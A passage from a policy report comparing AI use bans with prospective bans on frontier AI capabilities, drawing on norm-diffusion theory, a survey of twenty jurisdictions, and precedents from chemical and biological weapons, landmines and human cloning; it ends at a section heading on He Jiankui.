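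Use bans may have helped to provoke the campaign for pre-emption. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, justified it by pointing to a "growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes". An industry group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ballotpedia counted 64 on deepfakes in roughly the first half of that year. The counts use different definitions, but deepfake laws evidently made up much of the patchwork. The proposals that followed, however, mostly targeted laws on developers.

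Because of the same laws, some groups now also defend states' power to regulate AI. Public Citizen, which campaigns for laws on election deepfakes, urged Congress not to override state AI rules and later criticised the June draft. If it helps defeat pre-emption, it will also have protected the frontier laws. This is the clearest overlap between the campaigns, although defeating pre-emption would preserve states' power to pass a capability ban without adding support for one.

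By December 2026 no federal statute had overridden the states' frontier laws. A narrower bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers only in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Under that wording, a state might still be able to ban a capability outright, though developers would surely challenge such a ban in court. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan proposed a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. Neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

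Illinois's frontier-model law, SB 315, pre-empts city rules by reserving the regulation of AI to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Depending on how courts read that clause, Chicago may no longer be able to pass its own ban on a use of AI, in which case a law on frontier models will have made use bans harder to enact.

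## How norms spread between states, and how far AI bans have spread

New York and Illinois both copied much of California's frontier law within a year. National governments also copy one another, and *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how they do it. The paper defines a norm as a shared standard of how a certain kind of actor, here a state, ought to behave. Campaigners who cite existing AI bans as precedents assume that a norm against dangerous AI is already spreading and that a ban on frontier capabilities would be its next step.

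### The life cycle of a norm

Norms begin with people who have strong views about proper behaviour and try to persuade governments to share them. Finnemore and Sikkink call these people norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was one. After his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the Red Cross, which had to convince commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs often act from empathy, altruism or belief in an idea. They need an organisation to work from and, at this stage, allies inside each country. For example, before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations.

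As a rule of thumb, a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. Twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed, had accepted women's suffrage by 1930, 82 years after the US women's rights convention at Seneca Falls. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years. In May 1997, 60 governments, again about a third, supported the campaign against anti-personnel land mines, and more than 120 signed the treaty banning the mines that December.

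It also matters which states join. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their decision to back the ban in mid-1997 counted for more than the support of a country that had none. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. But a norm can spread without every critical state, as the land mine ban did without the United States.

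A norm cascade follows the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink took the term from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it in 1996 for rapid shifts in social norms within a country. Governments that have adopted the norm, helped by international organisations and campaign networks, press others to follow through praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. Those governments often give way even if few people at home are demanding it. Their leaders want to look legitimate to foreign governments and to their own citizens, to fit in with similar countries, and to think well of themselves.

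In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm out of habit and stop arguing about it. For example, hardly any government now debates whether women should vote. Lawyers, soldiers and officials absorb norms as part of their training, which helps norms reach this stage.

Finnemore and Sikkink describe their conditions for tipping as tentative. Scholars had not explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will, and many norms never do. The one-third figure describes a handful of cases, so it can give only a rough idea of how close AI bans are to tipping.

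### Grafting a new norm onto an old one

Campaigners can promote a new norm more easily by attaching it to one that people already accept, a tactic known as grafting. The argument that existing AI bans make later ones easier depends on this tactic. Association with poison, which earlier rules had targeted, helped sustain the ban on chemical weapons. Opponents of female genital mutilation won little support while they called it female circumcision, because many people approve of male circumcision. They won more support after they renamed the practice and campaigned against it as violence against women.

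Campaigners can build a connection between use bans and capability bans that few people saw before, so the first could still make the second easier even though, as critics point out, the two differ. But the reason for the old norm has to apply to the new one. Someone who rejects poison can easily see what is wrong with poison gas. People who reject social scoring mostly object to unfair treatment, and that objection doesn't apply to a model that can design a pathogen. The existing ban on biological weapons would be a more natural base for a limit on that model.

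Opponents can also attack a graft by appealing to other accepted norms. Labour and human rights activists once tried to establish global labour standards to protect vulnerable workers in poorer countries. Their opponents, mainly in those countries, invoked norms against imperialism and for free trade, and called the standards a new form of protectionism. The activists largely failed. Opponents of limits on frontier AI can make similar appeals, for example to national sovereignty, which President Trump invoked at the UN, or to free speech, which xAI invoked in court.

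Some norms also spread more easily than others because of what they forbid. Finnemore and Sikkink report evidence that norms spread well across cultures if they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially when the causal chain from the act to the injury is short. This may explain why the campaign for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful campaign against alcohol, run by many of the same people, did not. Bans on nudification nearly fit this description. The harm is not strictly bodily, but each image has an identifiable victim, sometimes a child, and the damage follows quickly. An engineered pandemic would be far worse, but the causal chain from training a model to the first death is long and so far hypothetical.

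### Organised defenders of the status quo

*Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (Bloomfield, 2015) argues that research on norms is biased toward success stories. Scholars studied norms that spread, so resistance looked like a delay before an inevitable outcome. Bloomfield calls those who defend an established norm against change "antipreneurs" and argues that they start with an advantage. Norm entrepreneurs have to show both that something is wrong and that their new norm would fix it, whereas antipreneurs need to defeat only one of these claims. People tend to keep existing arrangements unless these fail catastrophically, and even then they may keep them if no credible replacement is ready. A disaster involving a frontier model might therefore not lead to a capability ban unless somebody had already worked out a usable test and pass mark.

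Whaling shows that an established rule is hard to change, whichever side it favors. The International Whaling Commission could change its quotas only by a three-quarters majority, which at first protected the whaling countries. Their opponents recruited new members, and the commission grew from 17 states in 1979 to 39 in 1982, when it adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. The same voting rule then protected the moratorium. By 2015 the commission had 89 members, split about equally. Japan would have had to recruit about 89 new allies to reach a three-quarters majority and reverse the ban, not the roughly 45 that Bloomfield estimated. It left the commission in 2019.

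The EU's bans now have this kind of protection. A company that wanted to sell emotion recognition to employers would have to persuade the Commission, the Parliament and most governments to change the law. For frontier models, the status quo favors developers, because building such models is legal almost everywhere. A new use ban changes the status quo only for the use it covers.

Defenders of the status quo can also stop a new norm from building up precedents. A single contrary decision can cancel one precedent, but several in a row are hard to ignore. Opponents therefore have reason to fight each attempt to apply a new norm, even after losing the argument about adopting it. By this measure, even the EU's bans were weak in mid-2026, because regulators had almost no experience applying them.

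Opponents of an international capability ban would have many chances to block it. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, the General Assembly's resolutions are only advisory, and the International Court of Justice needs a state's consent to hear a case against it. Opponents could also delay a ban in smaller ways. In 2007 the UN Secretary-General asked for a special adviser and more staff to promote the "responsibility to protect", the principle that states should prevent mass atrocities. Opponents fought the request in the General Assembly's budget committee, and he did not get the money until 2010.

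Norms can also decay after governments have accepted them, even if they have reached Finnemore and Sikkink's last stage. The George W. Bush administration, for instance, promoted exceptions to the norm against torture.

### What twenty jurisdictions have banned

The most detailed evidence on how far AI bans have spread is an August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues. Between 8 June and 30 July, they searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions: Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Peru, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents that deal with general-purpose AI.

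The paper is a draft, and its data are still changing. An AI model helped to extract about four fifths of the records, but a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The jurisdictions are not a random sample, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole. One author works for The Future Society, which helps to run the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but this is less of a concern because the results mostly do not help the campaign's case.

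Of the 127 prohibitions in the survey, 90 target uses, 24 target capabilities and 13 target outcomes. About half of the use bans (roughly 45) are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans (about five). Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking or sets a capability threshold.

The survey probably understates what states forbid in these areas, because it leaves out defence, national security, and general laws that were not written with such AI in mind. For example, the count would not include a law against making biological weapons. Such a law applies to people who use AI to make the weapons, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a model that could help them.

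Most of the capability bans come from the Emirates (ten), Australia (six) and India (three). Many are closer to statements of principle than to law. Under Emirati ethics guidance, for instance, AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The only binding provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in the Emirates apply in a financial free zone in Dubai.

Governments that worry about the same danger have written different rules for it. New South Wales addresses loss of control with limits on self-replication and a switch to shut systems down. India asks for human approval before an AI system takes a critical action, and the EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. These rules share no threshold or trigger, which is a handicap if clear and specific norms are the most effective, as some scholars of norms argue.

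The strictest bans tend to be the hardest to enforce. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 include no way to detect a breach. Many of them are in criminal laws or ethics charters, which rely on complaints, while bans with conditions more often belong to a system that already has a supervisor.

These results support the theory of grafting, but not campaigners' use of it. Prohibitions are most common in manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice, where older law already forbade the conduct. Legislatures only had to amend a criminal code or an online safety law to cover the AI version. Governments have thus grafted AI bans onto laws that had nothing to do with AI, but the survey shows little sign that they have grafted capability bans onto earlier use bans.

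### How many states have joined

A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64 states. How close the number of states that have joined AI bans is to 64 depends on what counts as joining.

| What counts as adoption | UN members | Share of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices | 27 | 14% |
| Any binding rule on general-purpose AI, among the states surveyed | 35 | 18% |
| The same, plus the United States and China for their deepfake bans | 37 | 19% |
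| Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb | 64 | 33% |

The 35 states are the EU's members plus Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Peru, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Some of these eight may have binding duties rather than bans, so at most 35 of the states surveyed have binding bans. Taiwan also has binding rules but is not a UN member, and the table leaves out the United Arab Emirates because its binding rules cover only the free zone.

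The United States and China both ban some uses of AI. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent, and Chinese rules in force since 2023 forbid using deepfake technology to make or spread fake news. Neither country appears to have a national law that bans developers from building or releasing a frontier model because of what it can do.

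The survey and these two additions do not cover 148 UN members. If 27 of those have a binding ban on some use of AI, which is quite possible, the world has already passed the one-third mark on the loosest definition. Passing it that way would mean little, because a ban on fake news in one country and a ban on live face recognition in another are not the same norm. If support for voluntary texts counted, the norm against social scoring would have passed the mark in 2021, when UNESCO's members adopted a voluntary text that includes it.

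The EU's 27 members adopted their bans through a single law, which is weaker evidence of momentum than 27 separate decisions would be. Other countries have been slow to copy the EU. Chile's government proposed a bill modelled closely on the AI Act, but the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Brazil's bill has been in its legislature for more than three years, and Kenya and Nigeria have not passed theirs.

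EU rules can also spread through companies. Many firms rebuilt their data systems to comply with the EU's privacy law and then used the new systems everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that this is less likely with AI, because a company can sell the same model worldwide and vary only the paperwork. A use ban probably spreads even less this way, since the company can withdraw the forbidden feature only in Europe. A capability limit that forced developers to change the model itself could spread further, because training a separate model for each market is expensive. If so, a capability ban could reach other countries without relying on use bans.

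### One norm or two

At least two norms are developing, at different stages. The norm against making sexual images of people without their consent is probably closest to a cascade. The United States and the EU banned parts of this practice within 14 months of each other, under very different political leaders. The norm against dangerous capabilities is still emerging. It has entrepreneurs and an organisation in the Global Call, but few binding laws and no agreed wording.

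There are early signs of this second norm among companies. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking for evidence of a norm in how people justify their actions. By explaining why they still needed land mines in Korea, American officials showed that they recognised a norm against them. Similarly, OpenAI explained its safeguards when it released GPT-6 Astra, so it evidently thought that releasing a model with such hacking ability needed justifying. But the norm it was following seems to require precautions, which a developer can take without giving up the model.

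Governments have adopted model testing faster than they have banned anything the tests might find. Eleven of the surveyed jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, although only the EU's AI Office can act on the results. These bodies could help enforce a capability ban, but the use bans do not seem to have produced them. Schwab and colleagues found no ban that named one of these bodies as responsible for detecting breaches, though the EU's 2026 amendments give the AI Office power over some of the systems the EU's bans cover.

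Computing thresholds are another possible starting point. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and also requires that the model be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. If the EU and South Korea agreed on a number, other countries would have a definition to copy, which the existing use bans do not provide.

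Most of the leading models come from the United States and China, so both are critical states for a norm against dangerous capabilities. The land mine treaty had some effect without the United States because every country that joined had to stop laying mines. A capability ban without the United States and China would bind few of the companies able to develop those capabilities.

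## From banning the use of chemical and biological weapons to banning their possession

Chemical and biological weapons are the clearest case of a ban on use that grew into a ban on possession. In 1925 governments agreed in Geneva not to use poison gas or bacteria in war. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature 47 years later, in 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention did the same for chemical weapons in 1993, 68 years after the Geneva agreement. The United States and Russia belong to both conventions, so campaigners for AI red lines have good reason to cite these treaties.

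The *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), better known as the Geneva Protocol, is about a page long and does not mention production or stockpiles. The later treaties explicitly build on it. In the preamble to the biological convention, governments credit the Protocol with "mitigating the horrors of war". That convention has no explicit ban on use and relies on the Protocol for that, as Goldblat (1997) explains in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. The chemical convention reaffirms the Protocol and adds its own ban on use. However, diplomats routinely cite earlier treaties, so these passages do not prove that the use ban made the later treaties possible.

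### Why the use ban came first

Governments banned only the use of these weapons because they thought limits on production, research and trade were unworkable. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces this reasoning through the records of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. In 1920 the League's military advisers reported that limits on making gas in peacetime would not prevent its use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Experts from the five main naval powers reached much the same view at a conference in Washington in 1921–22. The American delegation proposed a complete ban on use anyway, and the others agreed. The resulting treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines.

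In May 1925, at a conference on the arms trade in Geneva, the United States proposed prohibiting exports of gas intended for war. Many of the chemicals also had industrial uses, and the delegates had no good way to distinguish exports for war from exports for industry. The ban would have left countries without a chemical industry unable to buy what their neighbours could make. Soviet Russia, which seemed likely to reject any limit, was absent. Nearly all the delegates on the conference's military committee thought a trade ban had little value unless states also gave up chemical warfare.

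The conference therefore took the passage on gas from the failed Washington treaty and turned it into a separate protocol. Poland asked for bacteriological warfare to be included. The American delegation had no instructions on the subject but accepted immediately. Governments gave up little by agreeing to this part of the ban, since experts had told the League a year earlier that germs had doubtful military value.

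The critics' view fits these events well. Governments adopted a use ban because they could not agree on anything stricter, so at the time it did not show that they would accept limits on production. But the clause on germs, which had required little sacrifice, covered the weapons that states later gave up first. The conference also left unresolved how to treat chemicals with peaceful uses, which League committees went on to study. They eventually defined a weapon by the purpose for which someone makes or keeps the substance, and both conventions rely on this definition, now called the general purpose criterion.

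### How gas acquired a stigma

For decades the Protocol did little to reduce stockpiles, and it even gave states a reason to keep them. It binds its parties only "as between themselves", and many governments added reservations saying they would no longer be bound if an enemy or its allies broke the rules. To be able to retaliate with gas, these governments had to keep a supply of it. The League tried and failed to negotiate a complete ban in the 1930s, and UN debates in the 1950s and 1960s were also inconclusive.

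The Protocol may have had more effect on how people saw the weapons. *Norms and Deterrence*, by Price and Tannenwald, examines why armies largely avoided gas in the Second World War. Historians usually say that both sides threatened to retaliate, governments abhorred gas, and armies were unprepared to use it. Price and Tannenwald argue that armies were unprepared partly because legal and moral opposition had stopped gas from becoming a standard weapon. Fear of retaliation also does not explain why the United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands. Gas would have been highly effective there, and the Americans faced no threat of retaliation in kind.

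The political scientist Richard Price calls this aversion a taboo. He argues that the longer gas existed without being used, the more firmly people believed that nobody should use it. By the end of the century the taboo had become a "solid red line", in the words of BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*. Even violations could strengthen it. After the large chemical attack in Syria in 2013, Price (2013) pointed out that both sides in the war denied using gas, which reinforced the view that no legitimate government would use it. Syria joined the chemical convention within weeks. Yet international investigators later concluded that its air force had attacked Douma with chemical weapons in 2018, so the taboo seems to have changed what the Syrian government admitted more than what it did.

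### Nixon's decision and the split between germs and gas

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Over the next three years the country destroyed its entire stockpile, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, although the programme had only just come to fruition after 25 years of work.

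Nixon also promised to ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1975, three years after signing the biological convention. The United States was therefore not legally bound by the use ban when it made the decision that did most to make a possession ban possible. If the Protocol influenced Nixon, it probably did so through the stigma on the weapons. His promise suggests that he saw use and possession as parts of one problem.

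Diplomats had long wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. By the late 1960s a joint ban looked unattainable, so Britain and a few other Western countries proposed banning biological weapons first. The socialist states and many neutral ones objected, but Nixon's announcement helped persuade them. Most states that joined the biological convention did so on condition that it counted as a step toward a complete ban on chemical weapons, and its members promised to keep negotiating that ban, which took them another 21 years.

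Legislators could copy this device by writing a duty to negotiate limits on capabilities into a ban on AI uses. The nearest equivalent in existing AI law is probably the EU's yearly review of its prohibited practices, but the European Commission only has to consider whether the list needs changing.

### Military value and the end of the Cold War

Goldblat gives a simpler reason why the biological talks succeeded quickly. Germ weapons are unpredictable and of limited value in combat, so a state that cheated would gain little, and negotiators felt safe without inspections. Chemical weapons are predictable and act immediately, so governments were unwilling to give them up without elaborate checks on their rivals.

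The Geneva Protocol banned the use of both chemical and biological weapons, so it cannot explain why the ban on possessing biological weapons came 21 years before the ban on possessing chemical weapons, but the difference in their military value can. Price and Tannenwald reply that armed forces often judged gas useful, which makes it hard to argue that states banned it because it was useless. The two accounts are compatible if stigma put both weapons on the agenda and military value determined which possession ban came first.

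The end of the Cold War also helped. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the principle of mandatory inspections at short notice, and in 1990 it agreed with the United States to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of its stocks. Goldblat lists 16 states that had withdrawn reservations to the Geneva Protocol by 1997, and 12 of them did so in 1990 or later. Better relations between the superpowers probably explain why the chemical convention was ready in 1993 rather than ten years earlier. They do not explain why governments abolished chemical weapons rather than, for example, incendiary bombs, which had destroyed whole cities.

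Meanwhile, Iraq's use of gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s had given the Protocol a purpose its drafters had not planned, as the legal basis for a UN mechanism to investigate such attacks. A use ban can lead to this kind of institution, though this one came more than 60 years after the ban.

### The Soviet breach

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it declared that it had no biological weapons. In April and May 1979, anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States accused the Soviet Union of running a biological weapons programme, but Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. In 1992 the Russian authorities admitted that the Soviet Union had breached the convention.

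The convention does not require states to declare what they hold, and nobody inspects them. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action. The lack of inspections can also hurt innocent governments. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of involvement in spraying a toxic "yellow rain" over parts of Asia. Scientists later found that the yellow material was largely wild honeybee excrement, but the Soviet Union had no impartial body that could clear its name. Talks on a verification protocol began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001.

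The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspectorate. A ban on frontier AI would need checks at least as strict as those for chemical weapons, because a government or company that cheated could gain a large advantage.

AI might be easier to inspect than germs in one respect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. A small group, by contrast, can produce dangerous toxins in premises that are hard to identify. The paper accepts that new methods of building AI could weaken its draft treaty. Inspectors would also still have to test the models, since chip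 records do not show what a model can do.

### Nuclear weapons and landmines

States limited nuclear weapons without first banning their use. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then banned most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Limits on a capability therefore don't require an earlier ban on its use.

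According to Price and Tannenwald, the stigma against nuclear weapons developed mainly inside the United States. Most Americans supported the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and opinion turned against nuclear use only after the far more powerful hydrogen bomb was developed. The nuclear limits of the 1960s also let five countries keep their arsenals, so they required less of the strongest states than the conventions on biological and chemical weapons did.

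Landmines moved from limits on use to a complete ban much faster. In May 1996 governments tightened a 1980 agreement on mines. Anti-personnel mines had to be detectable, and those laid outside fenced and monitored areas had to destroy themselves, but states could postpone some of these rules for nine years. Campaigners had wanted a total ban since 1992 and thought the new rules were far too weak. The talks required consensus, so a few reluctant governments could block anything stronger. In October 1996 Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside those talks, and 14 months later they signed a treaty in Ottawa that prohibits making, keeping and transferring the mines as well as using them.

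The weak rules of 1996 helped the campaign for a total ban mainly by disappointing people, as California's first assault-weapon ban did. They did not create the demand for a total ban, because the campaign was already four years old. A disappointing use ban on AI might lead to a capability ban just as quickly if a movement for the capability ban already existed and willing governments could go ahead without the others. The second condition is hard to meet for frontier AI, because a ban would need both the United States and China.

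The Ottawa treaty has since lost members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Delegates discussing gas in 1925 had much the same fear, that a state that obeyed the rules might face a powerful neighbour that had never accepted them.

### A stigma on the thing itself

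If AI followed the timetable of biological weapons, a capability ban would come in 2072, 47 years after the EU's first prohibitions took effect. That is far too late for campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years. The delay might be shorter for AI, since the world wars and the Cold War held up disarmament for much of the twentieth century, but the stigma against gas also took time to form.

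The stigma against chemical weapons attached to the weapons themselves. People who were horrified by gas attacks came to think that no decent country should own gas, and armies had not come to depend on it. The bans on AI uses mostly attach shame to what someone does with the technology. An official who uses AI to score citizens may be disgraced, but few people think worse of the software, and millions use frontier models every day for ordinary work. Nudification apps are an exception, because many people find the product itself repellent. Campaigners against a general-purpose model would have to create that reaction while companies and governments were becoming more dependent on the technology.

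Even the strong stigma against germ weapons did not produce a capability ban in the strict sense. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a state keep dangerous pathogens in quantities it can justify for vaccines, protective equipment or other peaceful purposes, and it does not restrict research. An AI treaty with the same wording would prohibit a model built to design weapons, but a company could still build a general-purpose model with the same ability if it had a peaceful reason.

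## Human cloning and embryo editing: bans on the application that left research open

The Biological Weapons Convention leaves research on dangerous germs lawful, and governments have drawn a similar line in human reproduction. Dozens of them forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically edited embryo, but some of these governments let scientists make such embryos in a laboratory. Such a rule is an application limit, a ban on the final use of a technique that leaves research on it lawful. The oldest of these limits have lasted more than 25 years, long enough to see whether they led to bans on the research itself.

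### Making an embryo and starting a pregnancy

To clone a person, a scientist would replace the nucleus of a human egg with the nucleus of one of that person's body cells. If the egg then divided, it would become an embryo with almost exactly that person's genes. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, explains that reproductive cloning and research cloning differ only in what happens next. In reproductive cloning, a doctor places the embryo in a womb. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo, which develops no further. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

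Embryo editing also has two stages. First, a scientist injects an egg or early embryo with a tool such as CRISPR, which finds a chosen stretch of DNA and changes it. Then, after five or six days, a clinic can transfer the embryo to a womb or freeze it, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. If a child is born, every cell may carry the change, including the cells that will become eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants can inherit it. Doctors also use CRISPR to treat patients with sickle cell disease, but the patients' children do not inherit those edits, and the bans do not cover them.

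Transfer to the womb is a convenient place to draw a legal line because it is a single, deliberate physical act that requires a patient and a clinician. Before transfer, the embryo cannot hurt anyone outside the laboratory. People who believe that human life begins at fertilisation reject this reasoning, because they believe research cloning creates a human being in order to destroy it. Their disagreement with supporters of the research ended the attempt to write a cloning treaty.

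### The treaty that failed

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a binding ban on reproductive cloning and leave research cloning for later. Spain and the United States supported a ban on both, and Costa Rica then proposed that states make all human cloning a crime, as *Variations and voids* recounts. Every government agreed that nobody should clone a baby. But some feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly endorse research cloning, and governments that allowed the research could not accept a total ban. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the decision. A year later governments agreed to write a declaration instead of a treaty.

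The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 members were absent, so only 44 percent of the UN's 191 members voted for it. The text asks states to ban human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Governments that oppose research cloning can read this as covering all cloning, while those that fund it can read it as covering only the forms that are incompatible with dignity. The two sponsors of the original proposal split, with Germany voting for the Declaration and France against it.

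Governments had a norm against reproductive cloning before talks on the Declaration began. UNESCO's members had rejected the practice in a declaration of 1997, and the Council of Europe had opened a binding protocol against it in 1998. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* therefore give the Declaration too much credit when they write that it "established a crucial global norm" against the harms of reproductive cloning. China, India, Japan, Britain and South Korea were among the states that voted no, and several opponents stressed in the explanations of vote published by the United Nations that they were against reproductive cloning. Singapore's delegate said members still agreed unanimously on banning it and complained that others had "hijacked" the initiative. Britain's delegate called the result a "weak, non-binding political statement." After four years of talks, governments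 had failed to turn the existing norm into a treaty.

Several supporters of the Declaration hoped it would be a step toward a complete ban, but more than 21 years later no treaty imposes one. UNESCO experts reopened the question in 2008 and recommended a convention against reproductive cloning only. They withdrew the recommendation in 2009, made it again in 2010 and dropped the subject in 2011 because governments could not agree. At one meeting a member asked why Germany and Brazil now thought a treaty premature when they had thought it timely in 2001. By 2015 governments were more favourable, but Langlois found no practical progress since then.

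In the cloning talks, a narrow ban that everybody supported failed because some governments insisted on a broader one. If states ever negotiate a treaty against letting AI launch nuclear weapons, a demand that it also limit the training of frontier models could block it in the same way. The governments that wanted a total ban on cloning expected a ban on the application to make a ban on the research harder to obtain, which is nearly the opposite of the precedent argument.

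American legislators had the same dispute. The House of Representatives passed bills to ban all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither, partly because many senators wanted to protect research. The United States still has no federal law that makes reproductive cloning a crime.

### Britain's ban and its licences

Britain treated cloning for research separately from cloning to produce a child. Under a 1990 law, anyone who creates or keeps a human embryo outside the body needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Researchers may not keep an embryo longer than 14 days. In early 2001 Parliament widened the list of purposes for which the Authority could license research, which allowed it to license research cloning.

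That November the High Court ruled that the 1990 law covered only embryos made by fertilisation. Cloned embryos are made without fertilisation, so on this reading the law did not regulate cloning. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001. The Act made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation, but it did not ban creating such an embryo. Higher courts later overturned the High Court's ruling, confirming that scientists needed a licence for research cloning.

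The regulator issued its first cloning licence in August 2004, to a team in Newcastle. In May 2005, two months after the UN vote, the team announced that it had cloned a human embryo. Britain had already said that the Declaration would not affect such work, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

In 2008 Parliament replaced the cloning act with a broader rule. A doctor may now transfer only a "permitted embryo", which must come from an egg and a sperm and have unaltered DNA. This rule bans edited babies as well as cloned ones, and Parliament adopted it several years before CRISPR made editing practical. The ban on cloning therefore probably helped produce the ban on editing, much as the EU's existing list of banned AI uses made it easier to add nudification. Research again stayed legal, and in 2016 the regulator licensed a team at the Francis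 Crick Institute in London to edit human embryos.

The ban on reproductive cloning may have protected research cloning, because ministers could assure worried voters that no scientist would be allowed to produce a cloned baby. If so, some governments at the UN had reason to fear that banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly endorse research cloning. A ban on releasing dangerous AI models could similarly reassure the public that building them is acceptable.

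Parliament has also relaxed the limit once. Since 2015 it has allowed licensed clinics to replace an embryo's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and carry a little DNA of their own, with healthy ones from a donor. By July 2025 eight children had been born after the treatment. The evidence for Parliament's decision came from years of research on embryos, and would not have existed if that research had been banned.

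Britain's regulator inspects laboratories, issues licences and keeps records, so it has most of what it would need to enforce a ban on research cloning. But Parliament created it to supervise fertility clinics and embryo research, long before banning cloning. Similarly, the EU AI Office's power to test frontier models does not come from the EU's use bans.

### What countries allow in the laboratory

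In 2020 Françoise Baylis and three colleagues published a survey of embryo-editing policies in 106 countries. Two of the four worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, an American watchdog group critical of the technology. The group's summary of the survey, *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, gives separate results for editing that leads to a pregnancy and editing that stays in the laboratory. The table covers the 96 countries with relevant policies.

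| Policy | Editing to start a pregnancy | Editing only in the laboratory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy found | 18 | 56 |

No country expressly permits the application, and 75 prohibit it. That is more than a third of the world's states, the rough tipping point that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest for a norm. Only 23 countries prohibit the research, so bans on the application are about three times as common. Schwab and colleagues found a similar ratio of use bans to capability bans for AI, although their survey counts provisions rather than countries.

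The survey covers a single year, so it cannot show which ban came first in the 23 countries. Some may have banned all embryo research for religious or ethical reasons unrelated to edited babies. The totals also include guidelines and professional codes, which carry no criminal penalties. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention is a binding treaty, but only 29 European countries belong to it.

*Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* adds that most existing law on the subject predates gene editing. Most legislators therefore gave up nothing when they banned it, because no company was selling it and no patient was waiting for it. People who want to ban superintelligence can fairly cite this as evidence that governments can prohibit something before it exists. But the companies that might build superintelligence are already rich and powerful, while embryo editing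 had no such industry behind it in the 1990s.

### He Jiankui and the laws that followed

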